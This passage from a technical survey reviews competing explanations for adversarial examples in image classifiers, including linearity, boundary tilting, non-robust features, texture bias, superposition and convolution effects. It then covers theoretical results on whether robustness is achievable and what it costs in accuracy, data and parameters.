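Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered throughout the space of possible images. A random image would almost never fall into a pocket, but every photograph would have one nearby. They thought this was possible because a deep network's output depends on the pixels in a highly non-linear way.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Designers favour nearly linear components because they make training easier. ReLU, for example, passes positive numbers on unchanged. In a linear classifier, thousands of tiny changes can all push the score the same way, as in the earlier example with 3,072 pixel values. To see whether deep networks behave similarly, Goodfellow's team changed a picture of a handwritten 4 by larger and larger amounts in the direction given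 by the signs of the gradient, and recorded the ten class scores. The scores rose and fell in straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over long stretches, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also attributes transfer to linearity. If networks trained for the same task all resemble one linear classifier, a change that fools one should fool the others, usually with the same wrong label. The paper tested adversarial digits made on a deep network against two simpler classifiers. One was linear, and the other was an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. When both the deep network and the simpler classifier were wrong, the linear one gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. The RBF network also misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits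 made to attack it, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted attack did badly even on their training images.

Tanay and Griffin pointed out a gap in this argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). More pixels let an attacker change the score more, but the score itself also grows, so the ratio between the two need not change. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. If the change is spread evenly, it is about 0.16 of the brightness range per pixel in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

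Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. Its images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training, the weights were near zero for pixels in the left half and equal for pixels in the right half. To change the label of an image with a black right half, an attacker has to lighten that half past mid-grey, and by then a person would change the label too.

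Near-linearity explains how small changes to an image add up when they line up with the weights, and why a single gradient step is often enough to fool the network. It doesn't explain why training produces weights that line up with faint patterns meaningless to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

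### Boundaries that run too close to the images

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different cause. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images. If a classifier's boundary tilts along a direction in which photographs hardly vary, it can separate two classes of photographs perfectly and still pass very close to every one of them.

Suppose that one measurement is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and a second is practically zero for both. A classifier that uses only the first measurement has its decision boundary at a distance of 1 from each animal. A classifier that adds 100 times the second measurement to the first gives every photograph the same label, but its boundary is only 0.01 away, so lowering the second measurement by slightly more than that changes a cat's label to dog. The training images don't reveal this problem because the second measurement is practically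 zero in all of them.

A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the tilt in their linear classifiers, so they regarded the most damaging adversarial examples as a symptom of overfitting. If overfitting were the whole explanation, the changes an attack makes should reflect accidents of one trained network, and another network trained on them should learn nothing about real cats and dogs. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction.

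### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any number f(x) computed from the image, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if, for the allowed changes δ,

average of the smallest y · f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose two features each have an average score of 0.5 on unaltered images, where a positive score points to the correct class. If an attacker can lower the first score by 0.1 and the second by 2, the averages fall to 0.4 and −1.5, and the second feature now points to the wrong class. Training for accuracy rewards both features equally because they are equally useful on unaltered images. The hypothesis is that photographs contain many patterns like the second feature, too faint for people to see, and that networks learn them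 because they improve accuracy.

The main experiment tested whether a network could learn to classify normal photographs from these patterns alone:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new class for each training image. One version of the experiment picks it at random. The other always takes the next class in the list, so every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
3. Use 100 steps of PGD to make the network give the image its new label, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. (Changing every pixel value by 8/255 would take 1.74.)
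4. Save the altered image with the new label.
5. Train a fresh network on these pairs alone, then test it on normal photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers repeated the experiment on photographs from nine broad groups of ImageNet classes. The table gives the accuracy on normal test images.

| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine ImageNet groups |
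|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the version with shifted labels, everything a person can see in a training photograph suggests the wrong class, yet the network classified 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. It must have learned about real deer from the faint changes that had turned cats into "deer". Those changes therefore contain patterns that correlate with the class in real photographs, which overfitting alone would not produce.

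The result may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label set, and adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just five designs.

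A second experiment tried to remove the faint patterns. For each training image, the program took a random other image and altered it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded as it had to the first image. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a partly robust network:

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
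| Original | ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with a robust network | ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the fragility depends partly on the data. Adversarial training still did much better, so other causes may also contribute substantially.

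### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether some visible, robust patterns had entered the altered images along with the faint ones. He trained a linear classifier using only ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. With the random-label set, it reached 23.5% on normal test images, well above chance, so robust features account for some of that set's success. With the shifted-label set, it reached only 6.81%, below chance. The 43.7% result from the shifted-label set is therefore more reliable evidence, and Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed that set to avoid this leakage.

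In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that an attacker can also find changes that contain no useful pattern. At every step, his attack pushes the target network towards the wrong class while keeping the predictions of ten other networks correct. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack used | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after relabelled training: true labels | Accuracy after relabelled training: shifted labels |
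|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to call cats "deer", as a person would have after learning from the same images. The PGD row also shows that the original result depends on the settings. At this budget, the visible content of the photographs influenced the new network more than the faint patterns did.

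His other example has no faint patterns to learn. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is -1, mid-grey is 0 and white is 1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9. When a ResNet18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 were enough to make it misclassify almost every test image. It was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. Memorising the wrong labels had bent the decision boundary towards the data, which is close to Tanay and Griffin's explanation.

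Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results. They had claimed only that useful faint patterns are one cause of fragility, and they noted that the attack whose examples taught a new network nothing was also the one that didn't transfer. This supports their account of transfer, but they don't claim that account explains every adversarial example.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the faint patterns are generally useful. They trained networks on images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. Some networks learned from labels and others learned without them, for example by removing noise from pictures. The researchers measured how much each network had learned by adding a simple classifier on top. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, non-robust features gave 64.5% of the accuracy of normal images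 when the network learned from labels, but only 14.1% when it learned by removing noise. Robust features gave 88.0% and 86.1%, respectively. The faint patterns look more like shortcuts for one kind of training than general facts about objects.

This changes little for an ordinary classifier, because it acquires the shortcuts by learning from labels. A second, more serious finding, from Li and colleagues, is that networks trained on the "robust" images had limited robustness under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget. Some of that weakness may come from the change of norm, since Ilyas and colleagues built their robust images with a network trained against ℓ2 changes.

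### Texture and shape

Some of the patterns that networks use, such as texture, are easy to see. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

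They then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures named the shape about 81% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues describe the gain in robustness as an improvement on certain corruptions, which is not evidence of robustness to attack. An attack of 8/255 leaves both texture and outline almost untouched, so a network could rely on shape and still compute that shape from faint, easily altered signals. Texture bias explains failures on unfamiliar images better than it explains adversarial examples.

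### Superposition

A more recent explanation concerns how a layer stores the features it detects. A layer with 512 outputs can give 512 features perpendicular directions, so that none affects another. Many networks need more features than that. ResNet-18, for instance, computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 numbers. A network can fit in extra features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that the presence of one feature alters the readings of others.

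Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Let "cat" have the direction (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1) and "grass" (0.71, −0.71). The layer adds up each direction multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the result by that feature's direction, which gives

cat reading = cat + 0.71 × grass

dog reading = dog − 0.71 × grass

The network correctly labels a picture with dog 1.0, cat 0.8 and no grass as a dog. Adding 0.2 of grass raises the cat reading to 0.94 and lowers the dog reading to 0.86, so the label changes to cat even though the animal is the same. With three dimensions, grass would have had its own direction and would not have affected either reading. The arrangement works well on normal images because most features are absent from most pictures and rarely interfere with each other. But an attacker can produce combinations of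 features that normal pictures almost never contain.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, since rarer features allow more overlap. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition and roughly halved the average interference between features. In these toy networks, then, superposition and vulnerability affect each other. The test is weakened because changing how often features occur also changes the data used to measure vulnerability, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide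 the effect.

To study a real convolutional network, researchers compared versions of ResNet18 that others had trained on ImageNet to withstand ℓ2 changes of different sizes. Because nobody can count a real network's features directly, they trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features, and treated a low rebuilding error as a sign of little superposition. The error was lower in more robust networks. A PGD attack also raised the number of active features per image from 126 to 351 in the last stage, but by less than half in earlier stages.

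These results fit the theory, but they are only indirect evidence that making a network more robust reduces superposition. Adversarial training might also leave fewer features active in each image, which would make a layer easier to rebuild even if the feature directions overlapped as much as before. Gorton and Lewis could not test whether reducing superposition makes ResNet18 more robust, because they had no way to reduce it.

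In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested toy classifiers on inputs labelled by a known rule, so they could check that an attack had not changed the correct label. The theory predicts the most damaging change to an input from the overlaps between feature directions, and the changes found by the PGD attack matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement, and random directions scored 0). With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 75.8% for four classes to 11.1% for eight. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

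Whether attacks transferred between separately trained toy classifiers depended on whether the networks had arranged their features alike. With independent inputs, the networks learned different arrangements and only 5% of attacks transferred. That rose to 98% when the inputs tended to occur together in a fixed cyclic pattern, which led the networks to learn nearly the same arrangement.

They also changed superposition directly in real image classifiers by narrowing or widening the layer just before the class scores. The table shows the results for a transformer on CIFAR-10, attacked with PGD at 2/255. The third column is the correlation between the attacks' measured side effects on other classes and those the theory predicts from the last layer's weights.

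| Width of the layer (for 10 classes) | Average overlap of class directions | Predicted against actual side effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

On a ResNet-50 the correlation fell in the same way, from 0.80 to 0.33. Overlap in the last layer affects which attack PGD finds, but removing most of it left accuracy under attack almost unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that fragility isn't simply due to a lack of capacity. The result is also evidence against last-layer superposition as the main cause in these networks, although overlaps in earlier layers could still matter. The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient to cause fragility, not that it is necessary.

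Tanay and Griffin found that penalizing large weights, a common way to reduce overfitting, made linear classifiers less fragile, but a designer can't assume that it will do the same in a deep network. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened this kind of penalty, the transformer used 6 effective dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### What is particular to convolution

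None of these explanations requires convolution, and transformers are fragile too. Convolution can still affect which parts of an image are easiest to attack. One possible reason is padding, the border of zeros that keeps activation maps at full size. A filter at the edge of the image takes part of its input from this border instead of the picture. Gavrikov (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacks often leave unusual changes along the edges, where the padding is. This suggests that the edges are a weak spot, but an attacker who could gain nothing there might do as much damage with equally small changes elsewhere.

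Pooling downsamples the image, which hides some shifts and exaggerates others. If a row of pixels has the values 0 0 5 5 0 0 0 0, max pooling over pairs keeps the larger value of each pair and gives 0 5 0 0. If the bright bar moves one pixel to the right, the result is 0 5 5 0, so the bar has doubled in width. This helps to explain why small shifts and rotations can change a label, but it explains much less about ℓ∞ attacks. If no value changes by more than ε, the largest value in a block can't change by more than ε either, so max pooling never enlarges the attacker's change. The weighted sums enlarge it by adding up many small changes, as in the linear example.

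One way to find which layers make a network fragile is to measure how far two images of different classes have to move before a layer gives the same output for both, since no later layer can then separate them. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, point out a flaw in this method. A layer that never maps two different inputs to the same output counts as perfectly robust, however badly it distorts them, because later layers could in principle undo the distortion. The early layers of a convolutional network usually have more outputs than inputs, so the method can't measure how much they contribute to fragility. Wang and Cullina instead pass a layer's output through a random projection to fewer dimensions and then measure the distance.

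Two invented layers show why this helps. Each receives two pixel values, a and b. The first returns them unchanged, and the second returns a and 100b. Neither gives different inputs the same output, so the original method rates both as perfect. The projection reduces each output to a single number, 0.6 times the first value plus 0.8 times the second. If two images have the same b but a values of 0.2 and 0.9, each must move by 0.21 for their projections to match after the first layer. After the second, each needs to move by only 0.0026, because a tiny change in b offsets the large difference in a. The projection reveals this distortion, although a later layer might still be able to correct it.

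*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports that, in ResNet152 networks adapted to CIFAR-10, the middle layers' outputs still largely fit the true class after a successful attack. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* finds that, in adversarially trained networks, all layers contribute to robustness but the early ones contribute more. These findings can both be true because a standard attack is optimized only to change the final label, so it need not change the middle layers' outputs any more than that requires. A network can still benefit from early layers that weaken the perturbation before it spreads. The jump in active features that Gorton and Lewis found in ResNet18's last stage is consistent with the ResNet152 result.

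How errors reach the layers during training may also affect robustness. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained networks one layer at a time, making each layer draw images of the same class together and push different classes apart. These networks lost accuracy more slowly under attack than networks trained by backpropagation. However, the main tests used fully connected networks, small greyscale images and one-step attacks, which can make a network look much more robust than it is, so it is unclear whether a convolutional network would benefit.

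### How the predictions differ

The table compares the different predictions that follow from each explanation. Several entries are inferences from the proposed mechanism, because proponents did not spell out every prediction. The clearest test so far is whether attacks transfer between networks. The strongest attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark transferred from a convolutional network to transformers on more than 90% of images, which is evidence that the causes lie in the data or the task rather than in details of convolution. Nakkiran's attack hardly transfers, which shows that networks also have weaknesses of their own.

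| Explanation | Transfer between networks | Adversarial training | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-linear behaviour | Common, often with the same wrong label, because networks learn similar linear functions | Works only if the network has hidden layers and enough capacity to become less linear | No gain from size alone while the layers stay nearly linear |
| Tilted boundaries and overfitting | Rare when the tilt comes from accidents of one training run | Moves the boundary away from the images, at little cost in clean accuracy | More fragile if the extra capacity goes into memorising |
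| Non-robust features | Common between networks that learn the same faint patterns | Discards useful patterns, so clean accuracy falls and the network needs more data | Little gain, because the patterns are in the data |
| Texture bias | Shared errors on images with misleading textures; no clear prediction for faint changes | No clear prediction | Little gain unless the training images change |
| Superposition | Common where the data lead networks to arrange features alike | Reduces overlap, so the network can store less | Uncertain, because larger models have more room but also store more features |
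| Padding and downsampling | Better between convolutional networks than to other designs | No clear prediction | No gain unless the design changes |

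## Whether adversarial examples can be avoided in principle

Some theorems show that under certain conditions every classifier has adversarial examples. Others show that robustness lowers accuracy or requires more training data or a larger network. The mathematics is sound, but these limits apply in practice only if the theorems' assumptions hold for photographs and trained networks.

### Why high dimensions help the attacker

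Isoperimetry concerns how much boundary a region of a given size must have. In high dimensions, any large region has so much boundary that most of its points lie close to the boundary.

Suppose an image of pure noise, with 3,072 values drawn at random between 0 and 1, is labeled "bright" if its average is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. Two such images are typically about 22.6 apart in ℓ2 distance, but each is only about 0.29 from the boundary between the labels. Changing every value by about 1.3 brightness steps out of 255 is enough to cross it. With more pixels, the distance between images grows, but the distance to the boundary stays at about 0.29.

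*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) restates a classical bound that holds for any division of the cube of all possible images into two halves, not only a division by average brightness. The share of images further than ε from a given half is at most exp(−πε²). For ε = 1.74, the ℓ2 length of a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, that share is below 0.01%.

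Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a theorem about classifiers. If a classifier assigns a class less than half of the cube, then the share of that class's images that are misclassified or have an adversarial example within ε is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, and equals 1 if the class is spread evenly. In that case, more than 99.999% of its images are vulnerable at ε = 1.74, even if the classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered images.

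### Photographs fill almost none of the space

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, unlike those in noise. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how little of the cube real classes occupy, using pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and the output of ten image generators. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary, and wrote its volume as exp(−λn) for n pixel values. For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96.

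At the smaller size, the box takes up about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube, so U is at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷. The formula therefore gives no guarantee for ε below about 28, which is more than the distance between two noise images. The volume estimates are rough because the team had only 300 original pictures of each kind of seed and made about 100 altered copies of each picture. Even so, the theorem would apply at ε = 1.74 only if λ were below about 0.004, so the assumption of an even spread clearly fails.

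The proof that adversarial examples are inevitable doesn't apply if each class is confined to a small region. They could still be unavoidable, because the classes might lie very close together.

High resolution did help the attacker in practice. The same team trained 192 networks on images from 64 to 400 pixels wide and measured the change needed to fool each one on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As the images grew, the mean squared change for the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold on the food pictures and more than twentyfold on the generated ones. The typical change per value on the food pictures fell from 4.5 brightness steps to 1.9. If the ℓ2 length of the change had stayed constant, as in the noise example, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry or network design is responsible.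 Tanay and Griffin saw no such effect when they enlarged digits for a linear classifier, so more pixels alone are not enough to help the attacker.

### Random convolutional networks

Other theorems assume that the network's weights are random, as they are before training, and assume nothing about how photographs are distributed. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, considers a network with two classes, where the sign of a single score gives the label. Each position in the input holds a list of d channel values, and the proof applies the same rotation to every list. Random first-layer weights have no preferred direction, so rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new weights. If the activation function is odd, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x), half of all rotations give a positive score and half a negative one (unless scores are exactly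 zero). By isoperimetry, almost every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite label, so a slight rotation of the input is enough to change its label.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, which followed in February 2026, proves that an adversarial example exists much closer to the input and that one gradient step finds it.

| | Daniely | *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* |
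|---|---|---|
| Distance, as a share of the input's ℓ2 length | At most about 1/√(channels per position) | About 1/√(all input values) |
| Activation function | Odd functions, or ReLU | Smooth functions, but not ReLU |
| Number of layers | Any number with odd functions, fixed with ReLU | Fixed |
| Channels | An even number in the input with odd functions; with ReLU, enough in every layer relative to the logarithm of the input size | At least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of positions, without growing much between layers |
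| Finding the example | No method given | One gradient step, with probability of at least 95% |

The theorems measure input dimension differently, which matters a great deal for photographs because they have only three channels. Daniely's theorem for odd functions requires an even number of channels. With four channels and 95% probability, the distance within which it guarantees an adversarial example is at least 3.8 times the length of the input, enough to replace the picture altogether. In the later theorem, the dimension is the total number of values in the input. The distance is then a constant that depends on the network, multiplied by about 1.8% of the input's length for 3,072 values or 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour image.

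The later proof combines three facts that hold with high probability. The score is at most some constant a in size, the gradient has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that far against the gradient therefore lowers a positive score by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is more than a, so the sign flips. The distance 2a/C does not grow with the number of pixels, whereas the length of the input does.

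Even this theorem doesn't strictly cover the usual image classifiers, most of which use ReLU and typically expand three colours into dozens of channels in their first layer. More fundamentally, the theorems concern untrained networks, whose labels are meaningless. They show that convolutional networks can be fragile before they have seen any data, so training does not have to create the weakness, but they don't show that the weakness must survive training. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, make the same objection to earlier work on random networks, since trained weights are not random.

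### Training can miss a robust solution

Frei and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on artificial data in well-separated clusters. They proved that training leads to a network that classifies new data well but changes its label after a small perturbation, even though a robust network of the same kind exists. Making the network wider does not prevent this. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had proved a similar result for robustness on the training examples. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes one way this can happen, in which training merges several useful features into a single average that is easier to disturb than the separate features.

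Training can also be too slow to reach the most robust boundary. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a network with two neurons and two training examples, at −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and training approaches it, but the remaining error shrinks only as 1/ln(t) after t steps. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to about a million.

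In each of these cases, a robust solution exists, but ordinary training fails to reach it or reaches it far too slowly. This is a reason to change the training method, although the networks studied are far simpler than an image classifier.

### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

A robust classifier may also have to give up some accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case where this is unavoidable. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many weak features, say 10,000, each have variance 1 and an average of +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label.

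A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean of 0.03 is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 moves the mean to three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero.

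| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

No way of combining the features avoids the problem. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1%, so it must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of that 5%. An attacker can take an input whose strong feature is right and shift its weak features so that it looks exactly like an input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier assigns at least four fifths of these shifted inputs to the other class, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.2 × 95% = 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

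More data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution. The weak features are a simple version of the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues later found in photographs. It remains uncertain whether photographs also lack a strong feature that predicts the label correctly nearly all the time.

### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues reply that the example depends on overlapping classes. The example's strong feature is sometimes wrong and its weak features can take any value, so inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes in four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses some of the ImageNet classes.

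| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. The distances between test images and training images of other classes were slightly larger in all four datasets.

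If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r. For example, a cat picture is at distance 0 from the cat class. If every other class is at least 0.212 away, then after a change of 0.031 the picture is at most 0.031 from the cats and at least 0.181 from the others, so the classifier still labels it a cat. Yang and colleagues also cite two calculations in which robustness to changes of the usual size did not force any minimum error on standard datasets.

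This is a good reply to the claim that a trade-off is inevitable on these datasets, but it does little to help build a robust network. The nearest-class rule needs every possible cat picture, not just the ones in the training set. The measured separation is also easy to achieve, because an ℓ∞ distance of at least 0.212 means only that at least one pixel value differs by 54 brightness steps or more, which is probably true of almost any two photographs, including two of the same cat.

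The datasets are also cleaner than many real sources of images. A camera at night may produce frames in which a dog and a fox look almost identical. The classes overlap for such images, and accuracy and robustness could conflict again.

### How much more data robustness needs

A robust classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from the available images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple two-class model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Each image in the model has d values and is made by adding random noise to its class's pattern. The pattern's values are around 1 in size, while the size of the noise grows as d^(1/4).

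A single training example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy if the classifier uses that example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. The noise in the example is unrelated to the noise in new images, so it largely cancels out over many pixels. An attacker can exploit this noise, however, by pushing every pixel against its weight. Averaging n examples makes the noise √n times smaller. The attacker can then lower the score by roughly ε · d · d^(1/4)/√n, while the true pattern contributes about d. For the pattern to win, one needs about

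n ≥ ε² √d

examples, up to a constant. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. Going from CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 photographs at the same budget would raise this requirement about sevenfold.

A robust classifier does not always need more training examples than an ordinary one. In a second model, every pixel is either −1 or +1, much like the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST. Rounding each pixel to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so robustness requires no extra examples. Robustness on MNIST is therefore weak evidence of robustness on photographs.

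Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give a much more extreme example. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each pattern of large features, and one tiny extra feature also reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature, but a robust one has to learn the rule because an attacker can erase that feature. For 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 22 large features, which form about 4.2 million patterns. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these patterns, and a classifier can only guess the labels of the rest. Real classes are surely easier to learn, since similar pictures usually have the same label.

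Experiments on photographs still suggest that a lack of training data seriously limits robustness. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples until, under attack, it correctly classified nearly all the training images, but it correctly classified only 47% of the test images under attack. Prach and Lampert found that larger training sets reliably improved robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

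The extra images do not all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and instability, where an attack changes the classifier's answer. Measuring and reducing instability does not require the right label, so the extra data is much cheaper to collect.

### How many parameters robustness needs

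Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a minimum network size. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the output can change. If L = 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. For n training examples with d values each and a network with p parameters, a network that fits the training labels more closely than their random noise allows must have

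L ≥ about √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the noise and the fit. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The formula gives 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters, 2.5 for one with 25 million, and 1 for one with 154 million.

The proof uses isoperimetry, the property that a smooth function on evenly spread data has nearly the same value almost everywhere. The probability that such a function matches n partly random labels is therefore only about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

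Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet network might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called their reasoning highly speculative because it relies on a guess that the effective dimension of the photographs is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values in each.

The requirement shrinks when the data is less evenly spread. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, November 2026) extended the law to data with more frequent extreme values. The original bound holds only if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. For larger networks the guaranteed bound is weaker, and Peter shows that some distributions permit smoother fits. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped the assumption of isoperimetry, which also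 removed the factor d. The table gives the network size each law requires for L to be around 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Assumption about the images | Parameters required | For CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | nd | 154 million |
| More frequent extreme values | n√d | 2.8 million |
| Values within fixed limits, nothing else | n | 50,000 |

Nobody knows which row describes photographs best, so the law is a poor guide to how large a network should be. It also doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise in the labels. And the law gives only a minimum size, which doesn't guarantee robustness, since the networks that Frei and colleagues studied stay fragile at any width.

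### Human vision as a counterexample

Prach and Lampert regard human vision as proof that accurate, robust classification is possible, because people supply the labels and small changes rarely affect their answers. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. These views are compatible, since a network that processed images as people do might be robust and still lose a few points of benchmark accuracy. The comparison is also incomplete, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system and run a white-box attack on it.

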